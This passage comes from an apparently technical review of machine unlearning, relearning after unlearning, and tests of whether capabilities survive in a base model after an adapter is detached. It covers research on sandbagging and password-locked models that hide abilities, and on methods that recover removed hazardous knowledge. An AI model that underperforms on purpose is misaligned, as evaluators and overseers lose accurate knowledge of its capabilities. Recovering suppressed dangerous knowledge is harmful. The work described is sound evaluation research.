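None of these losses includes a term for the weights that produce the answer. Suppose the right answer's score is 5 points above its nearest rival's, which makes it e⁵, or about 148, times as likely. Training could shrink that lead to zero. It could also leave the lead intact and strengthen another part of the network that subtracts 10 points from the right answer's score, making the rival 148 times as likely. Later fine-tuning that halved the subtraction would make the two answers equally likely, even if the fine-tuning data contained no information about which was right.

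Associations between words can survive in a similar way, as Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) showed with lists of first names in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B until it had memorised lists in which "Mark" repeatedly followed "Anthony", then applied unlearning until the model never produced the pair. Next they fine-tuned it on the same lists, cut off at "Anthony". "Mark" did not appear in this training text, but the model became more likely to write it after "Anthony". When the original lists contained the pair seven times, 17 steps of this training brought it back in all 100 test cases. With three repetitions it came back in 23 cases, and with one repetition it never came back. Unlearning had made both names less likely but had left a strong link between them.

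### Splitting the facts

Early relearning tests counted the steps or examples a model needed to regain its score. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, objected that nobody could say how many steps would show that the knowledge was gone, and that retraining on the forgotten facts could teach them again.

Under a strict definition of removal, the weights after unlearning should not depend on the removed fact. For example, the World Health Organization dates from 1948. If it had dated from 1949 and the training text had said so, the weights after unlearning should be the same, apart from random variation between training runs. Formally, the mutual information between the weights and the answer should be zero. Nobody can compute that for a large model, but a test can catch some failures.

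The test needs a set of facts that people can't guess from one another. After a developer applies unlearning to the whole set, a tester splits it at random, fine-tunes the model on one part and asks about the other. If the model answers those questions well, it can't have learned the answers from the retraining data, so its weights must have held them after unlearning.

Deeb and Roger ran the test on Llama 3 8B with three kinds of pretrained knowledge: the years of twentieth-century events, academic subjects from MMLU, and a set of questions on hazardous subjects. They retrained on 628 questions and tested on 157 others. Their unlearning data consisted of plain statements, while the retraining and test data were multiple-choice questions, so success did not depend on keeping one format. They reported

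recovery rate = (unlearned model's accuracy after retraining) / (original model's accuracy after the same retraining),

with both accuracies measured on the held-out facts.

The recovery rate was at least 88% for gradient difference, RMU and a method that trains the model on wrong answers, when unlearning lowered accuracy on retained material by no more than 5%. Even when Deeb and Roger made RMU so strong that accuracy on retained material fell to 25% in the historical dates test, retraining brought back much of the forgotten knowledge.

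The recovery rate somewhat overstates how much capability returned, because some correct answers come from guessing. If the original model scored 60% on four-option questions, a recovery rate of 88% would correspond to a score of about 53%. Guessing alone would score 25%, so the model would have regained about 79% of its original advantage over guessing.

The argument also fails if the retraining facts contain hints about the held-out ones. Deeb and Roger tested this by inventing names with random birth years and retraining a model that had never seen any of them. Its best score on the held-out names was 31.2%, so the names used for retraining provided little information about the held-out ones.

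Deeb and Roger then taught the birth years to a model by fine-tuning, applied unlearning and ran the test. The recovery rate was high again for RMU, but below 35% for gradient difference and training on wrong answers. If the original model scored between 90% and 100% on these questions, a model that had never seen the birth years would have a rate of 31% to 35%, so these two methods may have removed the facts almost completely. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes that are easy to reverse. In a correction to a post about the work, *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM*, they noted that they had seen this difference with only one dataset, though repeated runs agreed.

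To see whether the retraining test could detect knowledge known to be present, researchers trained birth years into the lower half of a model's layers, reaching 98% accuracy. They then froze those layers and applied unlearning to the upper half, which lowered accuracy on the targeted birth years to 35%. Retraining on some of those birth years raised accuracy on the others to 83%, about the same as the model's 82% on birth years it was meant to keep.

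A low score after retraining is less informative than a high one. If unlearning hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some facts might not recover the rest. The test also doesn't suit skills such as writing code, because nobody can divide them into two parts so that training on one teaches nothing about the other.

### Neurons that oppose the answer

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, looked inside models for evidence that unlearning works by subtraction. For each neuron, they multiplied its activation by the rate at which the answer's probability changes with that activation:

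A = h · ∂P/∂h

A neuron with a positive value supports the answer, and one with a negative value opposes it. Erasing knowledge should weaken the support, but most of the unlearning methods tested increased the opposition by more than they reduced the support. *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) had similarly found, by patching activations and restoring parameters, that unlearning by fine-tuning changes how a model retrieves knowledge but does not erase it.

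The product only estimates a neuron's effect, so Yang, Kim and colleagues also changed the training. They added a penalty to gradient difference to discourage opposition from growing, and checked whether less knowledge came back. They had an instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion weights unlearn facts about celebrities, then retrained it on a tenth of those facts and tested it on the others.

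Accuracy on the other facts rose from 0% to 68% after gradient ascent and to 48% after gradient difference. With the penalty, it rose only to 15%. This suggests that the opposing neurons had been hiding part of the knowledge, but NPO reached almost the same result, 18%, without the penalty. The test sets also seem to have been small, since 68.42% matches 13 right answers out of 19 and 14.81% matches 4 out of 27.

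Yang, Kim and colleagues put random guessing at 33%, so a model that doesn't know the answers should score about that. A score of 0% is hard to interpret because the model could be avoiding the right answers, which takes information about what they are, or failing to give valid answers. The 15% score that remained with the penalty is also below chance, which may mean that the model was still suppressing the facts.

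### Which texts bring knowledge back

Retraining can restore unlearned knowledge even when the retraining data contains none of the test answers. Hu, Fu and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on the Harry Potter books and related material, then applied unlearning. When they asked which character campaigns for the rights of house-elves, the model answered "Emily". They retrained it on excerpts from the books that left out every sentence with "Hermione" or "Granger", and it answered "Hermione Granger". After light unlearning, retraining brought the missing name back in more than 70% of tests, but longer unlearning made this harder. On hazardous subjects, retraining on general public information restored answers nearly as good as the original model's.

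Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) then measured how recovery depends on the topic of the retraining text. Their benchmark, BLUR, includes texts closely related to the removed subject, texts less related to it, and "Lorem ipsum", a scrambled Latin placeholder text. The table shows their results for gradient ascent. Each score is the percentage of the original model's answer that reappears in the same order.

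| Removed knowledge | After unlearning | Closely related text | Less related text | Placeholder text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | 29 | 49 | 35 | 29 |
| Hazardous science | 12 | 31 | 17 | 15 |
| Famous people | 18 | 29 | 27 | 16 |

Hu, Kale and colleagues concluded that retraining on text closer to the removed material brings back more of it, which the first two rows support. The third row fits less well, because the less related text, about car brands, worked nearly as well as text about films and celebrities. They also wrote that every retraining text raised the scores, but the placeholder text lowered the scores for famous people after all three unlearning methods they tested.

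Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, found a flaw in the comparison. The texts differed in length, and BLUR measures recovery after one pass through each, so the longer texts gave the model more updates. Yoon and colleagues allowed every text the same number of updates and used the highest score reached during them. With these changes, the closely related texts lost most of their advantage, and for Harry Potter the placeholder text worked about as well as the others. However, a score that fluctuates a lot is more likely to reach a high maximum by chance.

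Researchers suspected that the form of the retraining sentences mattered more for relearning than their topic. To test this, they took a Llama model trained on questions about 200 fictional authors and made it unlearn ten of those authors. The test questions gave an author's birthplace and date of birth and asked for the full name. One retraining set asked other questions about the forgotten authors, such as where they were born. Another asked for the full names of authors the model was meant to remember.

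To measure how alike two sentences were in form, they used

similarity = 1 − d / (length of the longer sentence),

where *d* is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one sentence into the other. The name questions had an average similarity to the test questions of 0.45, and the questions on the forgotten authors had 0.23. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, retraining on the forgotten authors brought back none of their names, however long it went on. Retraining on the name questions brought some back within a few updates.

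The failure of retraining on questions about the forgotten authors is surprising because those questions contained the authors' names. One asked in which city and country Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born, and the matching test question gave Kuwait City and a date and asked who was born there. The retraining questions about remembered authors contained no forgotten names, so the names that came back must have been in the weights. It is less clear that sentence form made the difference, because the two sets of questions also differed in task. The unsuccessful questions gave a name and asked for a birthplace, while the test questions gave a birthplace and asked for a name. Practice at naming authors might have undone a general suppression of naming authors.

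Under either explanation, a developer who tests an unlearned model by retraining it on text about the removed topic may see nothing come back, even though a user's unrelated fine-tuning data could restore the capability if it happens to have the right form. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a similar danger on the same set of invented authors. Some models seemed robust when retrained only on material they were meant to remember, but recovered most of the forgotten content when the retraining also included forgotten material. For every unlearning method, this mixture brought back the most.

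### Comparing with a model that never knew

Some of what a model recovers may be new learning or good guessing, and a comparison with a model that never had the knowledge can show how much. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Sleeping Secrets*, using GPT-2 Medium and people's email addresses. One copy of the model learned 100 addresses, then lost some of them during further training on Wikipedia text but could still give 42. With adapters that the researchers had trained without access to the real addresses, it gave an average of 63.

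The researchers attached the same adapters to a copy that had never seen the 100 addresses. Without the adapters, this copy gave 13 correct addresses, presumably because many addresses follow a pattern based on the person's name. It still gave 13 with them. The adapters therefore couldn't have supplied the other copy's 21 extra addresses by themselves, and the gain depended on what that copy's weights had kept from the earlier training. The comparison slightly favors the copy that had seen the addresses, because the researchers had trained the adapters on it. Training new adapters for each copy would settle whether that mattered.

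The effect also depended on the structure of the data. When Li, Chen and colleagues replaced the addresses with random pairings, the model recovered far less. Regular addresses may be easier to recover because a model can use their pattern to fill in what it has forgotten, while it would have to retain a random pairing in full.

A few studies have found unlearned models that relearn more slowly than a model that never had the knowledge. In *UNO*, Mandal and Gottwald (2025) trained an image generator from scratch without the unwanted images, then fine-tuned it and the unlearned generators on 20 of those images for 50 steps. They divided the increase in unwanted images from each unlearned generator by the increase from the generator trained from scratch. A ratio above 1 means that the unlearned generator relearned faster.

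For male faces, all four unlearning methods gave results between 1.3 and 1.5, which suggests that some of the knowledge had survived. For the handwritten digit 1, six methods gave results from 0 to 0.32. Mandal and Gottwald take these low results as a sign that the generators had forgotten the digit, but a generator that had only forgotten it should relearn it about as fast as one that had never seen it. A much slower one may have other damage or may still be suppressing the digit. The lowest result, 0, came from gradient ascent, which can destroy much of what a generator has learned. Each figure comes from a single run with 128 generated images, so small differences mean little.

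The generator trained from scratch is an example of data filtering, in which the developer leaves unwanted material out of pretraining. The Wikipedia experiment on gradient masking allows the same comparison for language models. The model trained without biology articles took 325 steps to learn biology, but the model treated with RMU took only 50, which suggests that RMU left most of the knowledge in place.

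Someone can still add the knowledge to a filtered model later, as those 325 steps show, but they have to supply the material and do most of the training themselves. Filtering also has to happen before pretraining, so a developer who discovers a problem in a finished model would have to pretrain again. Deeb and Roger consider that impractical for large models, and the expense is the main reason developers use unlearning.

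### Methods that resist for longer

Newer unlearning methods make recovery harder. Xiao and colleagues first asked why relearning is so quick. They described a model's activations by their principal components, which are directions ranked by how much the activations vary along them from one text to another. A few directions accounted for most of the variation, and unlearning mainly changed the activations along these. Relearning often reversed more than 90% of that change, but much less of the change along the minor directions.

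In a simplified mathematical model of the training, they derived the share of the change that relearning reverses:

share reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−c · σ² · T),

where σ² is the variance along the direction, T is the number of relearning steps, and *c* is a constant. Suppose relearning has reversed 90% of the change along one direction. Along a direction with a hundredth of the variance, it has reversed only about 2%, and reaching 90% there would take a hundred times as many steps.

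Their method, minor component unlearning (MCU), removes the high-variance directions from the activations before calculating the unlearning loss, so training has to rely mostly on the remaining directions. They tested it with Deeb and Roger's split on Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows percent accuracy on multiple-choice questions about a hazardous subject and on MMLU, which measures general knowledge.

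| Method | Before relearning | After relearning | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6 | – | 65.1 |
| RMU | 28.7 | 54.6 | 52.8 |
| RMU with MCU | 28.8 | 53.9 | 49.3 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 | 55.8 | 61.8 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2 | 37.2 | 65.0 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9 | 31.6 | 64.7 |

MLP Breaking trains the outputs of the MLP layers to point away from their original directions. CIR, an earlier technique, removes the high-variance directions from the weight updates. MCU helped very little when added to RMU alone, and most of the improvement in the last two rows came from CIR. But together they held accuracy after relearning to 31.6%, fairly close to the 25% expected from guessing, and general knowledge barely declined.

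This result shows strong resistance to the retraining that Xiao and colleagues tried, but it doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. Their formula predicts that a long enough run would reverse the change along every direction that varies at all. They argue separately that updates along minor directions tend to cancel out across examples, so even unlimited retraining couldn't reliably rebuild those directions. Much longer retraining runs would test that argument.

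NPO also resisted recovery in the experiment with email addresses. After a moderate amount of NPO, the model gave 71.0% of the addresses, and the adapters raised this only to 71.3%. After stronger NPO it gave 32.0%, and the adapters made no difference. Li, Chen and colleagues suggest that information removed by targeted training may be harder to recover than information forgotten as a side effect of other training. They tried only one kind of recovery, though, and Deeb and Roger's results show how much a method that uses some of the real facts can recover after other kinds of unlearning.

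One relearning method can also fail to recover knowledge that another method restores. In *Unlearning's Blind Spots*, Ha, Park and Yoon (2026) applied several unlearning methods to image classifiers, each time removing one class of image. Fine-tuning on a few examples of the class mostly failed to restore it, and where it worked better, it badly damaged the classifier's other abilities. But images of the forgotten class still formed a distinct cluster inside the network. A method that uses a few examples to locate this cluster restored the class, in some cases from a single image.

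A good image classifier can often group pictures of a class it has never seen, which lets people add new classes from a handful of examples. The cluster may therefore not come from training on the removed class. Restoring the class this way shows that recovery is easy, but not how much of the removed knowledge was still there. Trying the same procedure on a classifier trained without the class would show how much of the recovery comes from general visual ability.

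### What carries over to adapters

Unlearning changes a model's weights so that it stops doing something it could do before. Detaching an adapter leaves the base weights unchanged, so there are no opposing neurons or scrambled activations for later training to undo. The 88% recovery rate that Deeb and Roger found after unlearning therefore doesn't predict how much of an adapter's contribution a base model could recover. Their original model answered the questions before unlearning, so its weights held the knowledge, but a base model may never have had what its adapter supplied.

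Detaching an update can also undo unlearning. In *BLADE*, Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026) perform unlearning inside a LoRA adapter. They present this as an advantage because a developer can easily reverse a mistake by disabling the adapter, which leaves the original model intact. But anyone else who can detach the adapter also recovers everything it was meant to remove, without any relearning. Merging the adapter into the weights would prevent this, but the merged model might still relearn what was removed. Hu, Fu and colleagues found that a little fine-tuning restored most of the answer quality lost after unlearning with LoRA. They also report that unlearning is easier to undo when done with LoRA than when done by changing all the weights.

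The split-facts test works just as well on a base model after an operator has detached an adapter. In the Welsh example, a tester could train a fresh adapter on a few words and ask for the others. The model that already knew Welsh would answer correctly, and the model with no Welsh would fail. A base model would also fail if the detached adapter had stored staff numbers, because retraining on half the staff's numbers would not teach it the other half's.

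## Measuring how cheaply a capability can be recovered

The split-facts test can show that a base model holds a set of facts, but it doesn't measure what it takes to recover an ability. Recovery requires bits to describe the update, examples or rewards to train it, and computation to find it. A tester has to measure these three quantities separately because one can be tiny while another is very large.

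### Bits, examples and computation

The 13 parameters that Morris and colleagues trained take up 26 bytes. To find them, the researchers made three passes over the 7,500 problems in GSM8K and had the model write four answers to each problem on every pass:

7,500 × 3 × 4 = 90,000 answers.

Each answer earned a reward of 0 or 1, so a single run used up to 90,000 bits of reward to choose a 208-bit adapter. Morris and colleagues tried seven learning rates for each size of adapter and averaged over three random seeds. If they ran every combination in full, each size took 21 runs and 1.89 million answers. A better search would need fewer answers, as Kulkarni and colleagues found when they tuned up to four parameters with a few thousand sampled answers.

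The number of examples can be just as misleading, because a model can train on the same example many times. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B by RLVR on a single problem. Its score on MATH500 rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same score they got by training on 1,209 problems. But the model answered that problem 1,024 times in every training step. Its average score on six mathematics tests rose by 9.9 points between step 500 and step 2,000. By step 2,000 it had written about two million answers.

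That trained model has a short description, because the base model, one problem and the training recipe are enough to rebuild it, but rebuilding it takes work. In *From Grind to Grasp*, Sunehag (2026) calls this computational depth, the least work needed to produce something from a description close to the shortest possible. A longer description can reduce the work. For example, a chess program with a table of solved endgames uses more storage but doesn't have to search those positions again. Similarly, anyone with a saved adapter can skip the training that produced it.

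### The steps of the test

The tester first fixes a target score, the test problems, the token limit and the rule for marking answers. These details can decide the result. Morris and colleagues report two GSM8K scores for the same untrained model, 76% and 88.2%. If the target were 85%, only the lower score would suggest that the model lacked anything.

The easiest thing to try is a better prompt. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) counts a model as having a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out without supplying the capability itself. To test whether a model can translate French words, a tester may ask it to imitate a professional translator but may not paste in a French dictionary. If a reasonable prompt reaches the target, the model already had the ability and its weights don't need to change. The best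 prompt's score is also a fairer baseline for the later steps, because specifying the form of the answer removes many formatting errors.

Failing to recover a capability by prompting is weak evidence that the model lacks it. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) used a prompt that encouraged Mistral-24B to answer wrongly, which held its MMLU score to about 24%. Adding five correctly answered questions to the prompt lowered the score to 16%. A LoRA adapter trained on four correct answers raised the score to 65%.

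If no prompt works, the tester samples many answers to each problem. The base model can already reach the correct answers if they appear more often than guessing would produce them. Their frequency determines how much computing it takes to get one. A model that is right 2% of the time needs 50 attempts on average. The samples also show whether reinforcement learning would have any correct answers to reward. If 256 sampled answers to a problem are all wrong, the model's success rate on it is probably no more than about 1%, but it may not be zero.

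The tester then trains small adapters on increasing numbers of examples, perhaps 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, and tests each adapter on new problems. If a few examples produce a large gain on problems whose answers they don't contain or imply, the model's weights probably already contained most of what it needed. The test problems have to be new. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) trained models on one winning game of tic-tac-toe, and most then won nearly every game. Their opponent always replied in the same way, so a model could win by repeating the moves it had seen.

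Measuring recovery requires several fine-tuning runs for each amount of data. When Niyigaba and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of Qwen3-32B to undo the effect of a similar prompt, five runs with four examples averaged 64% on MMLU, with a standard deviation of 19 points. With sixteen examples, the average was 74% and the standard deviation was 2 points. A single run with four examples could have made the ability look easy or very hard to recover.

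After the runs, the tester plots the score against bits, examples and computation. The bit count can be the size of the adapter file or of the compressed training data, whichever is smaller. The computation should include failed runs, because someone trying to recover the ability would have to spend computation on those too. Sunehag adds that a comparison of computation has to give each system the same information, since a hint can replace a great deal of work.

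Finally, the tester repeats everything on a control, a model believed to lack the ability, to see how much it gains from learning the answer format or the task itself. This matters because even models with no hidden ability can improve. Two did so by 10 percentage points, one on science questions and the other on reasoning problems, when Taylor and colleagues trained them on one correct example of a task.

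A good control resembles the base model in everything except the ability. A filtered model like those in the relearning experiments would be ideal, but few testers can afford to pretrain one. A network with random weights is a poor substitute because it can't learn to format an answer from a few examples, so any formatting gain in the base model would look like a hidden ability.

### When format passes for ability

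Formatting can account for a large gain. Wang and colleagues found that training on a single problem raised the model's MATH500 score by about 30 points or more for nearly every problem they tried. The exceptions were problems on which the model rarely earned a reward. They think the gain from some problems may come mainly from fixing the format of the model's answers, and they also attribute a large part of the gain from the full training set to formatting.

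One of the problems asks for the wind speed that puts a certain pressure on a sail. Before training, the base model usually got every step right up to the last, a cube root. More than half its final answers were 12.7, which is correct to one decimal place, but the answer key had 12.8. The model therefore had very little mathematics to learn from this problem.

Wang and colleagues also trained the model with no reward for correct answers, using only a term that encourages varied token choices. Its MATH500 score still rose by 27.4 points, nearly three quarters of the gain from training on the single rewarded problem. Because this training contained no information about which answers were right, it must have changed how the model used what it already knew, or how it presented its answers, rather than taught it mathematics.

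A tester can check for the same effect by training another adapter on answers that have the right form but belong to other questions. Any improvement from that adapter comes from learning the form. The check may understate the effect, because the adapter might also learn to give wrong answers.

### An invented example

Suppose a model uses an adapter to turn plain-language questions into database queries and gets 80% of them right. An operator then detaches the adapter. A tester sets a target of 75% and trains new adapters for the base model and for a control model of similar size whose pretraining data contained almost no database code. The scores below are invented and show the percentage of new questions each model got right.

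| Training examples | Base model | Control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 4 |
| 10 | 62 | 21 |
| 100 | 76 | 27 |
| 1,000 | 79 | 58 |

Before training, the two models look equally incapable. Training on ten examples adds 57 points to the base model's score and 17 to the control's. If both models had the same trouble with the format, learning the format explains at most about 17 points of the base model's gain. The other 40 points most likely reflect an ability to write queries that the base model already had.

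The base model reaches the target with 100 examples, while the control is still well short of it with 1,000. But if the test has only 200 questions, a score of 76% has a margin of error of about 6 points, so the tester would need more questions to be confident that the base model had reached the 75% target.

Testing only at 1,000 examples would have shown gains of 74 and 54 points, which are much closer together, because by then the control is learning to write queries. The difference between bringing out an ability and teaching it is clearest at 10 and 100 examples.

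The information and computation needed should also be measured. Suppose the adapter has 10,000 weights of 16 bits each, or 160,000 bits in total. If each of the 100 training examples compresses to 80 bits, the examples take up 8,000 bits, so that figure plus the length of the training recipe is the better estimate of the information needed. If the tester tried five learning rates with three random seeds each, the computation needed includes all 15 runs.

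### Abilities locked behind a password

Checking such a test requires models with known abilities. Greenblatt and colleagues made them by training models to imitate a strong model when the prompt contained a password and a much weaker one when it didn't. Researchers can use the password to confirm that a password-locked model has the hidden ability, then measure how much of it they recover without the password.

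Greenblatt and colleagues locked models with about 7 billion weights on four main tasks: writing code, solving mathematics problems, explaining faults in code, and answering MMLU's multiple-choice questions. On the tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance. MMLU took a few hundred examples. The explanations of faulty code also improved quickly, but never became as good as they were with the password.

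Counting examples exaggerates the difference between tasks. A four-option answer carries at most 2 bits, whereas Vergara-Browne and colleagues needed about 76 bits for one worked GSM8K problem. If one such problem unlocks mathematics and 300 answer letters unlock MMLU, MMLU needs 300 times as many examples but at most eight times as many bits.

The quality of the examples also mattered. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained the locked models on answers from a weaker model, the locked models outperformed it but often stayed far below their own scores with the password, no matter how many examples were used. This would be a problem when testing for an ability beyond what the available teachers can demonstrate.

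The locked models were also trained with rewards alone to try to unlock them. In one method, the model wrote 640 answers in each of 50 rounds and trained on the best 64 from each round. This took 32,000 answers and no demonstrations, whereas supervised fine-tuning took a single demonstration and far less sampling. Training with rewards recovered most of the ability to write code and explain faults in it, provided the locked model was already good enough to succeed sometimes. It worked less well on mathematics, where a model imitating a very weak one hardly ever found a correct solution to reward.

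*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting, steering and fine-tuning as ways to bring out hidden abilities. The comparison covered ordinary password-locked models and models with a stronger lock, circuit-breaking, which also trains the model's internal activations to differ when the password is absent. On multiple-choice questions, prompting brought out the hidden ability behind both kinds of lock, while steering failed. On code, only fine-tuning worked on the circuit-broken models. The researchers recommend fine-tuning whenever a tester has the access it requires.

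Niyigaba and colleagues later tested more methods on four of these locked Mistral models. The table shows percent accuracy without the password. The fine-tuning results are averages over five runs.

| Method | Password-locked base | Password-locked instruct | Circuit-broken base | Circuit-broken instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting the model's answer for it | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Five solved examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
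| LoRA | 39.2 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 34.0 |
| Full fine-tuning | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
| Training selected attention heads | 52.3 | 51.6 | 57.1 | 39.2 |

The method in the last row looks for attention heads whose activity becomes less coordinated with that of related heads when the model underperforms. It trains a few parameters on those heads and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

No method was best on all four models. Prompts did much better than ordinary fine-tuning on the two password-locked models, contrary to what Hofstätter and colleagues' advice would suggest. Two of the fine-tuning scores are below the 25% that guessing would give on four-option questions, so those models were probably still avoiding some right answers.

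Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, had much more success with fine-tuning. They locked eleven models of 1.5 to 32 billion weights on school science questions and measured

recovery = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (score with password − locked score).

Fine-tuning recovered between 90% and 103% of the gap. The researchers also got steering to work, recovering 94% to 101%. Instead of adding a fixed amount to the activations *h* along a direction *v*, their method replaces whatever value the activations have along that direction with a chosen value *t*:

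h′ = h − (h · v)v + tv,

where *v* has length 1 and *t* is the average value when the password is present. In a small Qwen model, the ability stayed hidden until the value had moved about 60% of the way from its locked to its unlocked level, then returned abruptly. A push that is too small therefore achieves nothing, which may be why earlier attempts at steering failed.

This kind of steering takes little effort for someone who has the password. In two models, activations from two pairs of locked and unlocked answers were enough to recover 97% of the gap. Without the password, the method recovered only about 28% on hazardous-science questions. Someone trying to recover an ability from a base model has no password, so the higher figures understate the effort they would need.

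Taylor and colleagues tested two locked models based on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which was already instruction-tuned. Many passes over one correct example restored the hidden performance of both. On a set of computer-security exercises, one model gained about 35 points from this training, although supplying the password raised its score by only 13. Part of the gain must therefore have come from something other than removing the lock. The researchers also kept whichever stage of training scored highest on the test, which makes gains look larger than they are.

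### Why a failure proves less than a success

An ability is recoverable with a given amount of data and computation if at least one procedure reaches the target using no more than that amount. One success proves this, and the amount it used is an upper limit, since a better procedure might need less. A failure shows only that the procedure tried does not work with the data and computation it used. Similarly, Greenblatt and colleagues observe that it is hard to show through prompting that a model lacks a capability, because a better prompt may exist.

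Experiments on models known to have a capability show that failing to recover it can be misleading. Le and colleagues built a circuit-broken model with a password and tried to unlock it without the password, using steering, fine-tuning and other methods. None recovered more than 19% of the gap. A tester without the password might have concluded that the ability was gone, but the model still scored within 4 percentage points of the original when given the password. Niyigaba and colleagues' fine-tuning results of 55% and 58% on a different circuit-broken model suggest that even this kind of lock doesn't always resist fine-tuning.

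Scoring that is too narrow can also make recovery look more successful than it is. Le and colleagues applied steering to the circuit-broken model that Hofstätter and colleagues had released. Steering seemed to recover 89% of the gap when they scored only the probabilities of the answer letters. When they let the model write freely, much of its text was incoherent, and the recovery fell to 35%. The target should therefore describe the performance that someone would want to recover.

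Even when fine-tuning does produce an ability, the model may have learned it during the fine-tuning rather than already had it, so the test needs a control. The distinction may not matter much to someone worried about misuse, since a dangerous skill that anyone can get from a model with a few dollars of fine-tuning is a concern either way.

Testers can check their method by first hiding a similar ability in a model known to have it. If the method recovers that ability, then failing to recover the target ability from the base model is better evidence that the base model lacks it. But an ability that researchers have deliberately hidden may be unusually easy to recover. Greenblatt and colleagues had usually trained their models to perform well on the task before training them to hide the ability. In a toy experiment, models trained to hide an ability from the start needed two to four times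 as much data to recover it as models that learned to hide it in later fine-tuning.

The best evidence that a base model lacks an ability is a recovery curve no better than the control's at any amount of data. If both models need 1,000 examples to reach the target, the base model has no head start that the test can detect. The tester can then report that, with the methods tried, recovering the ability takes about as much data as teaching it, though a later method could need less.

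## What detaching an adapter undoes and what it leaves

If the base model stayed frozen while an adapter was attached, a recovery test gives the same result after detachment as it would have before the adapter existed. Detaching the adapter stops the behaviour but leaves it as easy to bring out as it was at the start.

### Why the cost stays the same

For a given task and score, the shortest-program measure C(T_δ | θ) from Vergara-Browne and colleagues depends only on the base weights θ. Training an adapter on a frozen base leaves θ as it was, and so does detaching the adapter. Therefore

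C(T_δ | θ after detachment) = C(T_δ | θ before attachment).

For the same reason, a training run that starts from the same weights, with the same data and settings, needs as many examples and as much computing time after the adapter is detached as it did before.

A successful adapter does tell its owner something about that cost. The adapter file is itself part of a working program, so

C(T_δ | θ) ≤ length of the adapter + length of the code that attaches it.

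This limit already held before anyone trained the adapter, but nobody knew it. For the 13-parameter adapter that Morris and colleagues trained on an instruction-tuned model, the limit is 208 bits plus the code. For a 10-megabyte adapter, it is about 80 million bits, which may be far too high if the adapter only brought out an ability the model already had.

*From Weights to Activations* (2026), a comparison of ways to adapt language models, rates LoRA as "fully reversible". That is accurate for behaviour. Konduru measures this kind of reversal with a recoverability factor:

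1 − (divergence from the base after rollback) / (divergence from the base with the adapter).

Small Qwen2.5 models scored 1, the maximum, on this factor after Konduru unloaded their adapters. But the factor measures the return of the old behaviour, not how many examples a model needs to regain the new one. In the Welsh case, the model that needs one example and the model that needs 3,400 would both score 1.

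No published experiment seems to have trained an adapter that only brought out an ability, detached it, and measured how much training it took to bring the ability out again. The conclusion is therefore an inference, though a fairly safe one. Identical weights can give different training results only by chance, so the experiment could mainly show whether something had altered the base during deployment. Comparing the weight files byte by byte would show that more easily.

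The argument doesn't show that the cost is low, only that it hasn't changed. How low it is depends on what the adapter did.

### Adapters that bring out an ability

When an adapter only brings out an ability the base model already has, detaching it removes the weights that made the model use that ability reliably. The base model still has nearly everything the task requires, so a better prompt, repeated sampling or a short round of fine-tuning may be enough to recover the ability.

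Recovering the capability can still take some work, such as finding good demonstrations or a way to check answers. But detaching the adapter adds no obstacle, so anyone who could have trained the original can train another from the same base.

### Adapters that store new content

When an adapter stores facts that the base model never had, detaching it removes those facts. The base model keeps its general knowledge of language and its ability to learn, but recovering the facts requires the adapter file, the training data or another source that contains them. Getting the model to produce them therefore takes a lot of work again, as it did before the adapter existed.

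In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing this. They trained a 26-million-weight model on children's stories without four of the 48 topics in the collection, then froze it and trained a LoRA adapter for each missing topic. To test recovery, they left a topic's adapter off and fine-tuned the model for 75 steps on 128 short passages from each missing topic.

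The table compares this with three other ways of removing a topic. A score of 0.80 means the model predicts the topic's stories as well as an ordinary model does after 80% of its training.

| Method | Topic available | Topic removed | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA adapter, detached | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Topic left out of training | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Removable module, trained with the model | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
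| Unlearning | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

Fine-tuning raised the score by 0.08 after the adapter was detached and by 0.09 for models trained without the topic. These gains are similar, as the argument predicts, because the frozen base was not trained on the topic either. The unlearned model gained 0.14 and scored almost as high as an ordinary model.

The base's lower scores after detaching don't show that detaching removes more than filtering does, because the base under the adapters was weaker to begin with. It scored 0.84 on ordinary stories, against 0.96 for the filtered models. Another flaw in the comparison is that the averages include configurations in which an adapter for another topic stayed attached.

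The base model that had never seen a topic still scored 0.69 on it, because a story about aliens uses much the same language as any other story. An adapter that stores new content therefore supplies only part of what the model needs for the topic.

Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison with a model of 800 million weights and adapters for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Detaching the adapters again worked about as well as filtering, including after the model was fine-tuned on about half a million tokens from each removed field. That is 1.3% of the text originally available for a field, so someone with more data might recover more.

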